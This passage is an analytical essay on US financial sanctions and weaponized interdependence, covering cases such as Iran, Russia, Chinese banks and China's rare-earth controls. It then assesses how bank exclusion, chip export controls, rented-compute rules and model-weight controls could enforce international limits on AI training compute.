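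By early December the campaign had hit banks from Egypt, Türkiye, Russia, Iraq and Pakistan, but no major Chinese bank, although China takes more than 80 percent of Iran's oil shipments. Trump was preparing to host Xi Jinping in September when the campaign began, which explains some of the restraint but not why earlier administrations also spared the largest Chinese banks. The Treasury has cut off small ones, such as Kunlun in 2012 and Bank of Dandong in 2017, the latter over North Korea.

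A further round of sanctions on November 23 targeted Iranian exchange houses and front companies. That day FinCEN linked nearly $15 billion of activity between January 2025 and August 2026 to possible Iranian shadow banking (Shalal, 2026, *US imposes sanctions on dozens linked to Iran's shadow banking networks*). This is about $9 billion a year, the same as FinCEN's estimate for 2024. The two estimates may use different methods, but they provide no evidence of a decline.

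Cutting off ICBC or Bank of China would hurt American importers who pay Chinese suppliers through them, and China could retaliate, for instance by restricting rare-earth exports. The economist Cliff Tan told the South China Morning Post in 2020 that shutting China's foreign exchange authority out of global banks could force it to sell some or all of its $1.08 trillion in US government debt. Tan thought the first Trump administration had considered drastic action against China's access to dollars and rejected it as too disruptive.

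The Treasury has no reason to sanction a bank that complies, so the lack of sanctions on large banks does not by itself show a limit on American power. But officials suspected Chouzhou, a much smaller bank, for years and still held back, partly because they feared Beijing's reaction. The United States therefore seems constrained even against banks too small for their failure to shake world markets.

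But a threat that Washington will probably never carry out can still influence a large bank, because even a slight risk to its dollar business can outweigh what it earns from sanctioned customers. The same was true of the smaller banks that dropped North Korean customers.

The bank has a stronger reason to keep those customers if Beijing orders it to. The Communist Party controls senior appointments at the state banks, so a manager who defies such an order is much more certain to be punished than one who risks American sanctions. Beijing has made little use of that power so far. It left Lam without an account, and its 2026 order protects only five refineries. American influence over the state banks therefore depends partly on what the Chinese government will tolerate.

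US authorities can also penalize a bank without cutting it off entirely. In 2016, New York's state regulator fined Agricultural Bank of China, one of the four largest state banks, $215 million for weak money laundering controls and for obscuring payment details at its New York branch. The Treasury could also use Section 311 against a single overseas branch, as it proposed for Banque Misr, and leave the parent's dollar accounts open. It has not yet tried this with a major Chinese bank.

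## When control of a hub fails to change behaviour

Foreign banks have usually dropped a customer when keeping it put their dollar accounts at risk, but governments have been much less willing to change policies that Washington objects to. Several critics of weaponized interdependence start from this difference.

### Costs and concessions

Drezner argues that control of a hub makes a state more likely to attempt coercion but does not guarantee success. Earlier research found that sanctions work best when the demands are clear, other countries join in, no rival power supports the target, and the two sides don't expect many more disputes. A government that does expect more disputes worries that giving way now will weaken its position in the next one. States are therefore most eager to sanction the adversaries least likely to yield.

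A hub helps with some of these conditions, since Washington needs fewer allies and a rival power can't easily build a substitute network for the target. But it doesn't reduce hostility. Drezner points out that American secondary sanctions worked on European allies, while the first Trump administration's financial sanctions on Iran and Venezuela won no concessions.

Sanctions can be useful even when they don't win a concession, for instance by leaving an adversary less money for weapons. Drezner also allows that data from a hub may help a government choose its targets better. This is a better defence of the theory than saying it only explains how a state can watch and exclude others. That would abandon part of the original claim, because Farrell and Newman wrote in 2019 that states could use networks to "compel policy change" and deter unwanted actions.

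### Iran before and after 2018

The United States has put Iran under severe financial pressure twice, with very different results. Drezner, in *The Dangers of Misunderstanding Economic Interdependence*, calls the American and European sanctions that preceded the 2015 nuclear agreement the most prominent success of this kind of coercion. *Weaponized Plumbing*, Pelc's 2023 review of a later book by Farrell and Newman, treats Iran's loss of access to SWIFT in 2012 as the turning point and reports that the country's exports fell by 75 percent. Much of that fall probably came from the oil embargo and the threats to foreign banks that began at about the same time. Politics also helped bring about the agreement. In 2013 Iranians elected a president, Hassan Rouhani, who had promised to negotiate, and the United States accepted that Iran could keep enriching some uranium.

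After President Trump left the Iran nuclear agreement in May 2018, American sanctions without European support did about as much economic damage as the joint sanctions did in 2012. According to Drezner, Iran's oil exports soon fell by more than half, its economy shrank by 6 percent and its currency lost over 60 percent of its value. The International Monetary Fund reported that Iran's official reserves dropped from $122.5 billion in 2018 to $4 billion in 2020.

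Iran responded by abandoning the limits it had accepted:

| Date | Iran's step |
|---|---|
| May 2019 | Stopped observing the limits on its stocks of heavy water and enriched uranium |
| July 2019 | Announced enrichment to 4.5 percent, above the agreed 3.67 percent |
| September 2019 | Dropped the limits on research into advanced centrifuges |
| January 2020 | Announced that it would observe no operational limits at all |

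Estimates of the time Iran would need to make enough uranium for a bomb fell from about a year under the agreement to a few weeks in 2021. That April, Iran began enriching to 60 percent, close to weapons grade.

Nathaniel Ewing, a US Air Force captain, objects in a review of Drezner's edited volume that Iran was violating the agreement anyway. But international inspectors had repeatedly confirmed that Iran was keeping to the main nuclear limits, and Iran waited a year after the American withdrawal before openly abandoning them. The timing suggests that Iran was reacting to the pressure, perhaps to gain something it could trade for relief.

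Ewing also values financial pressure as an extra step a country can take before using force. In Iran's case, it did not prevent a war. Israel and the United States bombed Iranian nuclear sites in June 2025 and began a much larger war on February 28, 2026.

### Russia since 2022

The sanctions imposed after Russia seized Crimea did not deter the invasion of 2022, and the much harsher ones that followed did not reverse it. Western governments froze roughly $300 billion of the Russian central bank's reserves, about half the total. In April 2022 the International Monetary Fund expected Russia's economy to shrink by 8.5 percent that year, but it shrank by less than 2 percent and grew again in 2023. Russia was still fighting in Ukraine at the end of 2025.

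According to *The New Network Literature* (Stuster, 2021), a review of the volume that Drezner edited with Farrell and Newman, the political scientist Thomas Oatley considers why financial sanctions work much better against some targets than others. Writing before Russia's 2022 invasion of Ukraine, Oatley noted that sanctions had worked against terrorist organizations and had brought Iran to negotiate, but had been less effective against stronger powers like Russia. Unlike a terrorist group, Russia had oil fields and powerful trading partners, so it could sell its oil to China and India and buy electronics through Chinese and Hong Kong companies.

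Around 2023, Drezner called China's support for Russia meager and argued that China valued its trade with the West more. China had refrained from shipping weapons, but its exports to Russia rose sharply that year, and some of the goods had military uses. So dependence on Western markets seems to have limited China's help without ending it.

The sanctions on Russia are easier to defend as a way to weaken its army than as a way to change its policy. Drezner accepts that they may weaken the army over time. Late or expensive components can matter in a long war even if Moscow never concedes anything. It is hard to say how much they have mattered, because nobody can observe how Russia would have fought without sanctions.

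### Why a government uses a hub

Whether pressure works is a separate question from why a government applies it. According to Drezner, Michael Mastanduno notes in a chapter on when the United States is likely to exploit its hubs that opportunity and willingness do not always coincide. In the first half of 2025, for example, Washington kept adding sanctions on Iran but held back on Russia.

Farrell and Newman argue that a state needs suitable domestic institutions as well as control of a hub, but this can't explain the choice between Iran and Russia, since the same Treasury offices handle both. Drezner adds that using a hub costs the sender less than an ordinary trade embargo, so governments will try it more often, even against allies.

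Governments may also use their control of a hub without knowing what will happen. In 2018 the Trump administration came close to bankrupting Rusal, a Russian aluminum company, and ZTE, a Chinese maker of telecommunications equipment. Drezner writes that the administration neither anticipated nor intended either outcome.

### Whether finance is a special case

Ewing thinks SWIFT is the clearest example in the book and the examples from other fields almost all lead back to finance. Some of the chapters, as Stuster describes them, support this view. Emily Meierding finds that the United States does not dominate energy production and sales, and that its influence there comes from SWIFT, trade in dollars and its protection of shipping. Mikhail Krutikhin concludes that Europe's efforts to find other suppliers hampered Russia's attempts to exploit its gas exports.

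States can exploit other networks too, but it may cost them more. Florian Bodamer and Kaija Schilde studied the American decision to expel Türkiye from the F-35 fighter program. Turkish companies had made some of the parts, and replacing them was expected to cost more than $1.5 billion, whereas ordering Citi to close a foreign bank's account costs the US government almost nothing.

Natasha Tusikov's example of WikiLeaks, which publishes secret documents, suggests that finance is not the only sector that works this way. Under American pressure, companies stopped processing WikiLeaks' payments, revoked its web domain and shut off its storage on Amazon's servers. But WikiLeaks was a small organization, so its case shows little about pressure on a large country.

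### China's rare-earth controls

China provided a much bigger example in 2025. It processes about 90 percent of the world's rare earths, a group of 17 metals including several used in magnets for electric motors and guided missiles. On April 4, two days after President Trump announced sweeping tariffs, China began requiring export licences for seven of the metals and for magnets made from them. Within weeks carmakers were running short, and Ford stopped work at a Chicago plant for a week.

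In June the two governments agreed on a framework under which China would resume approving exports and the United States would lift some of its own restrictions. On October 9 China announced far broader controls, which would have required a licence for some goods made abroad if Chinese rare earths made up as little as 0.1 percent of their value. The United States had long applied its export controls to foreign goods in a similar way.

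In November China suspended the October rules for a year as part of a trade truce. The United States in turn suspended a new rule that extended its export restrictions to companies at least half owned by those on its lists. So China used a chokepoint to help change a specific American policy, although the truce also covered tariffs and other disputes.

Farrell and Newman revised their argument that year in *The Weaponized World Economy*, a Foreign Affairs cover story that described the June deal as "the true opening of the age of weaponized interdependence". For more than two decades the United States had exploited chokepoints in finance, information and technology on its own, and now it had to defend itself against countries that controlled other chokepoints. They had already expected in 2019 that China would gain such power, so they mainly changed their view of how exposed the United States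 was. Their account now resembles Keohane and Nye's more closely, because it recognizes that both sides in a dispute can be vulnerable.

Iran lies along a different kind of chokepoint, the Strait of Hormuz, through which much of the Gulf's oil is shipped. Modern Diplomacy's *The Weaponization of Interdependence* (2026) groups such sea routes with financial messaging and technology supply chains, and treats Iran as an example of both the success and the limits of coercion. However, a strait is a network hub only in a loose sense, because Iran's position comes from geography and a shipowner choosing another route doesn't have to persuade other users to switch.

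### The line between old and new kinds of power

Pelc mostly agrees with Farrell and Newman but finds it hard to separate network power from "more conventional types of power". For example, the United States had to bargain with European governments for SWIFT's data, which Pelc sees as old-fashioned diplomacy as much as a new kind of power.

Farrell and Newman tried to distinguish two kinds of sanctions in *Weaponized Interdependence and Networked Coercion* (2021). Traditional sanctions deny a target access to the sender's own market, while newer ones deny it access to the networks on which the world economy depends. One way to apply this distinction is to ask whether the threat would still work on someone who doesn't trade with the sender. A threat to a Dubai bank's account in New York can pass that test, because the bank needs the account to pay people in other countries.

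China's export controls of April 2025 do not qualify as weaponized interdependence. China was withholding its own exports, as any dominant supplier can, and the theory adds little to an ordinary account of market power. The October rules come closer, because China used them to claim authority over trade between two foreign countries.

Information is easier to classify. Carnegie Endowment (2026) gives the example of Google, which can infer from people's searches that an epidemic is starting. Being able to close its large market does not give a country comparable information.

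### Whether using a hub drives others away

Pelc argues that power over a hub shrinks as soon as a state exercises it. Stuster quotes a similar view from the historian Harold James: "The nemesis of hegemony used to be overextension; now it is overuse."

Drezner gives an example from the satellite industry. In 1999 the United States, worried about technology leaks, stopped American companies from supplying satellites for launch on Chinese rockets. China turned to suppliers in France, Russia, Britain and Ukraine, and within six years the American share of the satellite export market fell from 73 percent to 25 percent.

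But lock-in makes the dollar much harder to replace than satellites. The dollar was on one side of about 89 percent of currency trades in April 2025, slightly more than in 2022, according to the Bank for International Settlements. The yuan's share rose from 7 to 8.5 percent. Pelc doubts that foreign banks will adopt China's alternative to SWIFT, because they find Beijing even less predictable than Washington.

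Stuster questions whether overuse is the cause, because a rising power like China would probably build its own institutions even if the United States never sanctioned anyone. The possibility of exclusion is reason enough. Banks in heavily sanctioned countries have turned to the yuan, which somewhat supports James's view over Stuster's, but banks elsewhere have hardly done so.

### When pressure has changed policy

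A government has reason to give way if it expects the relief to be worth more than what it must give up. For example, a government whose country loses $50 billion a year to sanctions, and which values the security or prestige it would lose by obeying at $30 billion a year, has reason to obey if it expects the sanctions to be lifted in return.

| Situation | Expected gain from obeying | Cost of obeying | Choice |
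|---|---|---|---|
| Relief is certain | $50 billion | $30 billion | Obey |
| Relief has a 50% chance | $25 billion | $30 billion | Refuse |
| Sanctions cost twice as much, but relief has a 25% chance | $25 billion | $30 billion | Refuse |
| Relief has a 50% chance, and the demand is half as large | $25 billion | $15 billion | Obey |

Control of a hub mainly increases the economic damage that sanctions do to the target. This damage may achieve little if the target doubts that complying will end the sanctions, or if complying would endanger something it values more than money. Allies can increase the damage by closing off alternatives, and they can make the promise of relief more believable by joining the agreement that offers it.

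The actual cases fit this reasoning fairly well:

| Case | Demand | Allied support | Prospect of relief | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iran, 2012–2015 | Limits on its nuclear program | Strong | Set out in a written agreement | Iran accepted limits |
| Iran, after 2018 | Twelve demands, including no enrichment and withdrawal from Syria | Europe objected | Doubtful, since Washington had just left an agreement | Iran expanded its program |
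| Russia, after 2022 | An end to the invasion | Strong in the West | Unclear | Russia kept fighting |
| Rusal, 2018–2019 | Its main owner had to give up control | Little | Delivered within weeks of the final deal | He gave up control |

These cases are few and differ in many other ways. The Rusal case suggests that a small enough demand can succeed without much help from allies, though the demand was aimed at a company and its owner, who were far less able to resist than a state. American allies were united over Russia, but their unity did not make up for the size of the demand or for China's trade with Russia.

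Sanctions relief may be the hardest condition to meet, because it depends on private banks as well as governments. Iran had shipped out most of its enriched uranium by the time the nuclear sanctions ended in January 2016. The Obama administration then told European banks that they could do business with Iran again, but according to Pelc they stayed away for fear that Washington would restore the sanctions, which it did in 2018. Iran's negotiators now have to allow for the possibility that a later president will do the same, and that the banks will stay away even if he doesn't.

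## Which features would carry over to enforcing limits on AI development

Suppose several governments agreed to cap the computation that anyone may use to train an AI model, and a developer exceeded the cap. The governments could try to cut the developer off from dollars. They could also restrict its access to things it needs more directly than dollars, such as advanced chips, the machines that make them, or processing power rented from a data center. A developer who copies an existing model instead of training one needs that model's weights, the numbers learned in training that determine how it behaves.

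| | Dollar clearing | Advanced chips and chipmaking tools | Rented compute | Model weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concentration | Ten banks hold 77% of network centrality | One or a few suppliers at each key stage | Several very large clouds, many smaller ones | None once copies are public |
| US legal reach | Firm over US banks, disputed over foreigners who pay through them | Extends to many foreign-made chips | Reaches foreign data centers through their chips | US dropped its specific control in November 2026 |
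| Continuous need | Every day | Only to expand or replace a fleet | Every hour | None, except for chips to run the model |
| Visibility | Names and amounts, rarely goods | Good at first sale, poor after resale | Operator sees the load, perhaps not the real customer | Very poor |
| Private enforcers | Banks | Chipmakers and distributors | Data center operators | Companies that keep their weights private |
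| Substitutes | Other currencies, at a cost | Chinese chips, older chips, better algorithms | Other data centers, chips of one's own | Other published models |

### Few makers, many buyers

Chip production is even more concentrated than dollar clearing. ASML, a Dutch company, is the only commercial supplier of the extreme ultraviolet machines that print the finest circuits, so a chipmaker cut off from ASML cannot buy comparable machines elsewhere. TSMC, in Taiwan, makes most of the advanced AI processors that American companies design. South Korean companies supply much of the fast memory those processors use, and Japanese companies supply important tools and chemicals.

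*Squeezing Neoclouds Pushes NVIDIA Back Toward Its Rivals* (Tunguz, 2026) reports that Nvidia, the leading designer of AI chips, had $107.6 billion of data center revenue in one quarter. The largest cloud companies accounted for $60.1 billion, or 56 percent. Smaller cloud companies and AI developers made up most of the rest.

Nvidia's largest customers are also becoming its competitors, because they design their own chips. Chen (2026), in *Hyperscale capex dollar is buying less Nvidia*, reports that the five largest cloud operators spent $181.5 billion on property and equipment in the June quarter of 2026. Nvidia's sales to such customers equaled 26.8 percent of that sum, down from a peak of 33.2 percent three quarters earlier. The total includes land and buildings, so the percentage isn't Nvidia's share of the chip market, and higher building costs alone could have lowered it.

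A shift from Nvidia's chips to Google's or Amazon's would have little effect on enforcement, because TSMC makes those too and American law covers the companies that design them. A shift to chips that Chinese companies design and make would matter much more. The exclusion-cost formula for finance suggests that even a small independent supplier can greatly reduce the harm of being cut off, if it has spare capacity.

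### A legal claim that follows the chip

The United States claims authority over many chips that never enter the country. Under its foreign direct product rule, a chip from a factory in Taiwan can fall under US export controls because the factory used American technology, software or equipment. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a rule in force since November 19, 2026 keeps this claim worldwide for advanced computing chips.

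The argument resembles currency-based jurisdiction, because in both cases an American input brings a deal between foreigners under US law. But the claim over a dollar payment covers only that payment as it passes through an American bank, while the claim over a chip continues through every later sale and some changes of use. A data center in Malaysia that bought chips for local customers, even secondhand, might need an American license if it later wanted to give Chinese companies large-scale access.

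Dodge's objection to the dollar cases could apply here. A court might doubt that an American tool in a Taiwanese factory gives the United States a genuine connection to a sale from Taiwan to Thailand. TSMC still has a strong reason to comply because it needs American equipment and maintenance, much as a foreign bank needs its New York account.

### Renting chips abroad

Chinese developers that could not import Nvidia's best chips could still rent them in other countries. In July 2026 Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, accused the Beijing company Moonshot AI of doing this illegally. He said Moonshot had bought servers with Nvidia's GB300 chips and used others in Thailand, "likely to train its AI models", according to ChinaTechNews.com's *Moonshot used banned Nvidia chips for Kimi K3* (2026). Even the White House apparently did not know exactly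 what the chips had computed, and it made the accusation only after Moonshot had released Kimi K3.

The November rule restricts such rentals by controlling the chips. Anyone who exports, resells or transfers covered chips needs a licence if they know the chips will go into a data center that gives "significant" compute to companies from China, Macau or other countries under a US arms embargo. A Singapore subsidiary counts as Chinese if its ultimate parent is headquartered in China. Data centers that already provided such services have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to get a licence.

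"Significant" means more than 12 million units of total processing performance, which is a chip's speed multiplied by the bit length of the numbers it works with. Nvidia's 2022 H100 chip scores about 15,800, so the threshold is roughly 760 H100s. If each performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, about 40 percent of its theoretical speed, 760 would need a little over a year to perform 10²⁵ operations and more than ten years for 10²⁶. That many chips is enough for ordinary business use but too few to train the largest models in a reasonable time.

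A customer could try to stay below the threshold by renting from several data centers. The rule adds up the compute of "linked" centers, meaning those networked to work as one. That should cover one training run spread across several sites, but perhaps not separate experiments at unconnected ones.

The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) gives an early indication of the effect. People familiar with Moonshot said the company expected the time between its major releases to grow from six months to a year or more if it lost all its overseas compute. Another Chinese developer, Z.AI, had planned to release its next flagship model in November, but the new rule could push the release into 2027, though the model was already late for other reasons. These expectations came from unnamed sources within days of the rule taking effect, so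 they are better evidence of how much the companies rely on rented chips than of what the rule has achieved.

Demand also appears to have fallen. Asian data centers were looking for American customers to replace Chinese ones, and the hourly rental price of an Nvidia B300, a more recent chip, fell 7 percent, from $7.72 at the end of October to $7.19 in late November. The price drop could have other causes, such as new supply.

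Rented compute is the closest match to a dollar account, because the customer needs it continuously and the provider can end access almost at once. Renting 10,000 B300 chips at $7.19 an hour each costs about $1.7 million a day. A developer that can't pay, or that the provider refuses to serve, loses the chips as soon as its account closes.

### Chips that keep working

A developer that owns its chips is in a much stronger position, because the chips keep working after their maker stops selling to it, whereas access to dollars can end in a day. The developer still needs electricity, spare parts and technicians, but it can pay for most of these in local currency.

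Suppose a country has 100,000 advanced chips when its suppliers cut it off, and loses 20,000 of them each year. After two years it has 60,000. But developers keep finding ways to train models with less compute. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) estimates that the compute needed to reach a given capability has been falling about sixfold a year. At that rate, each remaining chip would do the training work of 36 at the start, so the 60,000 chips together could do about 22 times as much as the original 100,000 (0.6 × 36).

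Other countries would be buying more chips in the meantime. World AI computing capacity has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022, according to Emberson's *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months*. The last column below compares the fleet's share of world capacity with its share at the cut-off, assuming growth continues at that rate.

| Years since cut-off | Chips left | Effective training capacity (start = 1) | Share of world capacity (start = 100) |
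|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100,000 | 1 | 100 |
| 1 | 80,000 | 4.8 | 24 |
| 2 | 60,000 | 22 | 5.5 |
| 3 | 40,000 | 86 | 1.1 |
| 4 | 20,000 | 259 | 0.2 |
| 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A country under a chip ban falls far behind its rivals but still becomes able to train much more capable models than before. Two years of a ban would therefore work well for keeping a lead, but the same ban could fail within a year or two if its purpose is to stop anyone from building a model above a certain level of capability.

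The sixfold estimate is very uncertain. Ho and colleagues placed 179 models on one capability scale, using their scores on 38 benchmarks. Within families of models trained in the same way, they found that capability rose by about 0.168 points each time compute grew by a factor of *e* (about 2.7). Among the leading models, the capability reached with a fixed amount of compute rose by about 0.297 points a year. Matching a year of that gain through compute alone would take *e* raised to the power 0.297/0.168, or about 5.9 times as much compute.

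The figure of 0.168 comes from only three families, all versions of Meta's Llama. Depending on the family, the yearly improvement ranges from nothing to fiftyfold. After two years, the fleet would have 60 percent of its starting capacity with no improvement and 1,500 times its starting capacity with fiftyfold improvement. But the direction of the result doesn't depend on the central estimate, because an improvement of 30 percent a year would make up for the lost chips over two years.

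The example assumes that the country keeps up with new methods. It could read published research and study published models, but leading companies keep many techniques secret, and developing new ones takes compute for experiments. A country cut off from chips might therefore improve its methods more slowly than the rest of the world.

### How little compute a strong model needs

On December 4, 2026, Anthropic disclosed that most of the Claude models it released that year took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train, including some that advanced the state of the art. Many Claude models had needed less compute than outsiders thought. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish concluded that a regulatory threshold of 10²⁶ can miss powerful models, according to 凤凰网's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026). Since June, Anthropic has recommended a threshold of 10²⁵ for large developers. McCandlish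 thinks the lower threshold would affect Anthropic more than most of its competitors, so the proposal isn't obviously self-serving.

*backslashN's Shortform* (2026), on the forum LessWrong, called the disclosure "really bad news" for agreements that depend on monitoring compute. One proposal, Plan A, would let researchers publish better algorithms on the assumption that governments were monitoring every cluster large enough to use them dangerously. If a strong model needs far less compute, smaller, unmonitored clusters become dangerous sooner. A reply pointed out that Anthropic had said "most" models, so its largest ones may have used more compute.

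Rental costs show how a lower threshold would affect enforcement. Suppose 10,000 B300s each perform 10¹⁵ useful operations a second, a round but plausible number.

| Size of training run | Time on 10,000 chips | Rent at $7.19 an hour |
|---|---|---|
| 10²⁶ operations | 116 days | $200 million |
| 10²⁵ operations | 12 days | $20 million |

A bank normally has 30 days after noticing suspicious activity to report it to FinCEN, so a 12-day run could be over before the report was due. The payment wouldn't stand out either, because $20 million is only about six times the average CHIPS payment. Banks already struggle to recognize purchases for weapons programs, and a data center's invoice needn't show what the customer computed.

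However, the final training run is only part of what a leading developer spends. Anthropic's bill for compute and infrastructure came to almost $10 billion between July and September 2026, according to Josh You's *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*. That is about 50 times the rent for the 10²⁶ run above, though it covers much more than training a single model. A limit on a company's total compute would be easier to check than a limit on one run, but it would do less to stop a small developer who repeats what others have already worked out.

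A trained model can be very easy to move. Z.AI built its latest release on a model with 750 billion parameters, the learned numbers that make up its weights. At one byte each, they take up 750 gigabytes, which fits on an ordinary portable drive. Once a developer has published the weights, nobody can recall the copies, and new users can run them without the developer's permission or help.

In January 2025, the Biden administration issued a rule to control exports of some unpublished model weights. The Trump administration announced that May that it would not enforce the rule, and the November 2026 rule formally removed the control. US law could presumably still apply to the theft of weights, but stopping stolen weights from spreading would be much harder than stopping a payment.

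Companies that keep their weights private and sell access over the internet have more control, because they can close a customer's account much as a bank can. OpenAI and Anthropic have used this control against distillation, in which a developer trains a model on a stronger model's answers. Their safeguards partly explain Z.AI's delay. Chow (2026), in *Trump tech official accuses China’s Moonshot AI of stealing from Anthropic*, reports that Kratsios also accused Moonshot of large-scale distillation from Anthropic's Fable 5. Developers have a commercial reason to stop distillation because it helps their competitors, whereas banks screened their customers carefully only after very large fines.

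### Whose consent Washington would need

Taiwan, the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea have authority over companies that the chip supply depends on. Washington can pressure these companies through their use of American technology, but it would prefer their governments' agreement. The Netherlands and Japan introduced their own controls on chipmaking equipment in 2023, after American lobbying.

The four governments would find a general limit on AI harder to accept than a ban on sales to China. Their companies sell heavily to American customers and those customers' suppliers, and could lose much of that business under a general limit. Washington could threaten to cut off ASML's American parts, but ASML has no competitor that could replace it, so carrying out the threat would also endanger the supply of chips to American companies. The United States had a similar problem with SWIFT, which it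 could not act against without hurting its own banks.

Governments of countries that host data centers can also help enforce limits. The November rule added license requirements for chips going to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil. The Business Times reported that Malaysia was going to alert its data centers to companies on American blacklists. It also cited a New York Times report that Speedmatrix ran Nvidia chips for Alibaba, the Chinese technology group, at a data center in Johor, Malaysia. Local officials can inspect the building and demand the contracts, which may be the only way to find the real user behind such an intermediary.

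### The export-control agency's job

When OFAC publishes a name, thousands of banks can check it against their customers that night. By contrast, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which administers the chip rules, has to find out where chips went after the first sale, who rents them and where the renter's ultimate parent has its headquarters. Customs records don't include the renter or its parent, and the chips may change users without being moved.

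The agency has one advantage over bank investigators, because large clusters are far fewer than payments and each needs a building, power and cooling. Inspectors would have a manageable number of places to visit if they knew where to look. This advantage does not extend to clusters near the rule's threshold, because 760 chips fit in a modest server room.

BIS relies on chip sellers and data center operators for much of this work. These companies have less practice than banks at checking customers, and the rule applies when they have "knowledge" of the forbidden use, which can be hard to prove. Bureaucracy Times' *Washington Tightens AI Chip Controls in Five Countries, but Enforcement Questions Remain* (2026) questions whether the agency has the capacity for the new controls. Requiring licences for five more countries probably means more applications and inspections, although the rule exempts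 qualifying users headquartered in the United States.

BIS may not fully control its own rules either. BIS (2026) announced that the rule was "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council. The Treasury could bring its experience with sanctions to chip controls. But the people who have to grant the licences and inspect the data centers would then not have written the rule.

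### Proposals for agreements

No international agreement in force appears to cap how much compute a developer may use or how capable a model it may build. The EU's AI Act and California's SB 53 use compute thresholds to impose duties, such as managing risks and reporting serious incidents, but neither sets a maximum size. The AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations poses a systemic risk, and SB 53 covers developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶.

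AI companies have discussed adopting limits themselves. In November 2026 Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed "common limits" based partly on pretraining loss, which measures how well a model predicts text after the first stage of training. Each company would commit not to cross a limit until it was good enough at understanding and monitoring its models. Kaplan (2026) responded for Anthropic in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, publishing the company's loss curve and welcoming work on shared measures.

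Loss has an advantage over compute as a basis for limits because it reflects better algorithms as well as more chips. But Kaplan warns that loss leaves out reinforcement learning, the second stage of training, which teaches models to write code and solve science problems. Two models with the same loss could therefore differ greatly in ability. The company training a model also measures the loss on its own computers, and nobody outside can infer it from a payment or a chip sale, so an agreement between governments would need inspectors with access to the training run.

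Such an agreement should still include compute monitoring. Lower thresholds would make monitoring harder, but the largest clusters are still where developers can exceed a limit by the most. Similarly, financial pressure helped bring about the nuclear agreement with Iran, but inspectors had to check the uranium.

### A company in a small country

Suppose a developer in Moldova rents 10,000 chips in Malaysia to train a model above an agreed limit. If OFAC sanctioned the developer, American banks and cloud companies would have to refuse its business, and its own bank would probably drop it as well. The Malaysian data center might not receive the $1.7 million a day it was owed, and it could lose its own access to dollars and chips if it kept serving the developer. The training run could stop within a day or two.

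Bank exclusion is best suited to a developer that has no large government behind it and needs to make payments continuously. Even so, the US government would have to learn of the training run before it ended, and would need a legal basis for designating the developer. The president could declare an emergency over the foreign threat under IEEPA, or Congress could pass a law authorizing the designation.

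Exclusion would do much less if the developer had paid in advance or owned its chips. Moldova's government could still switch off the power or send the police, so persuading it would be more useful than another order to the banks. If the developer had already published its weights, neither measure would undo the violation.

### China

The United States has already used bank exclusion in a case involving AI, though for theft rather than for exceeding a limit on development. On October 19, 2026, it sanctioned five Chinese entities linked to Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer: a company he founded, the startup investor MiraclePlus, and three MiraclePlus affiliates. China Money Network's *US Sanctions Five Chinese Entities Involved in Theft of Google Trade Secrets* (2026) cites prosecutors as saying that Ding took more than two thousand pages of confidential information on Google's AI technology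 between May 2022 and April 2023. A jury convicted him in January 2026.

According to OFAC's *Protecting American Intellectual Property Act of 2022 (PAIPA) Designations* (2026), the sanctions on the MiraclePlus funds block all their property under US jurisdiction and forbid payments through American banks, currency deals under US jurisdiction, large American loans and significant American investment. ABC News' *Beijing blasts US sanctions on 5 Chinese firms tied to ex-Google engineer* (2026) reported that Beijing objected strongly.

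The measures came three and a half years after the thefts ended, and a response that slow would come far too late to interrupt a training run. The measures may also do limited harm. Two of the funds are called "RMB Fund" in English, which suggests they raised their money in yuan. They can presumably keep investing it in Chinese startups, though they will find it harder to attract foreign money or invest abroad.

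A large Chinese developer would be in much the same position. It could pay its staff, electricity bills and Chinese chip suppliers in yuan, and would need dollars mainly to pay for foreign chips and data centers and to deal with foreign investors. American chip rules already restrict its access to foreign chips and data centers. The rule on rented compute could double the time between Moonshot's releases, and dollar exclusion seems unlikely to add a comparable delay.

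ICBC and the other state banks might still drop a single developer to protect their dollar business, as they seem to have done with Carrie Lam. If the Chinese government ordered them to serve the developer, Washington would have to threaten the banks themselves. It has avoided doing so even over Iranian oil, and China could retaliate with its rare-earth export controls. If the Chinese government had signed the agreement and wanted to comply with it, it could stop the developer more quickly than any foreign bank could.

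### The United States

The leading AI developers are American, so the country that controls dollar clearing could also be the one that breaks an agreement to limit AI development. OpenAI and Anthropic can pay American cloud companies through American banks, and those payments settle over systems under US law. No foreign government can order Fedwire to refuse them. IEEPA would not help block them either, because it requires a threat that comes at least in large part from abroad.

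If an American company exceeded the limit against the US government's wishes, the government could fine it or get a court order to stop it without using the payment system. Enforcement would be harder if the government approved of the violation or carried it out itself, perhaps in a secret military project. The EU could order SWIFT to disconnect American banks, but that would disrupt Europe's own dollar trade and barely affect payments within the United States.

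Other countries have more influence over chips than over dollar clearing. The four chip-producing governments could withhold new processors, memory or equipment, and China could withhold rare earths. But Taiwan, Japan and South Korea rely on the United States for their defense, so they are unlikely to do this together. Existing chips would also keep working. If world capacity grows 3.3-fold a year, about 70 percent of it is less than a year old at any time, so an American developer would have fairly new chips when a boycott began.

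This problem would affect enforcement against other countries too. Morrison Foerster describes the November rule as part of a longer American effort to keep Chinese companies from getting the compute for frontier models. The rule restricts Chinese customers but not American ones, regardless of how safely they work or how large their models are. If the same agency enforced an AI agreement, other governments could reasonably suspect that Washington was using the agreement to protect its lead.

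A shared body could reduce that suspicion by deciding who had broken the limit before any country imposed sanctions. The UN Security Council could not do this as it now works, because the United States and China could each veto a finding against themselves. Clayton and colleagues argue that countries have less need to build substitutes for a hub if its owner credibly limits how it will use it, which gives Washington a reason to accept some outside judgment. But if such a body ruled against the United States, the Treasury would still have to give the order to American banks.
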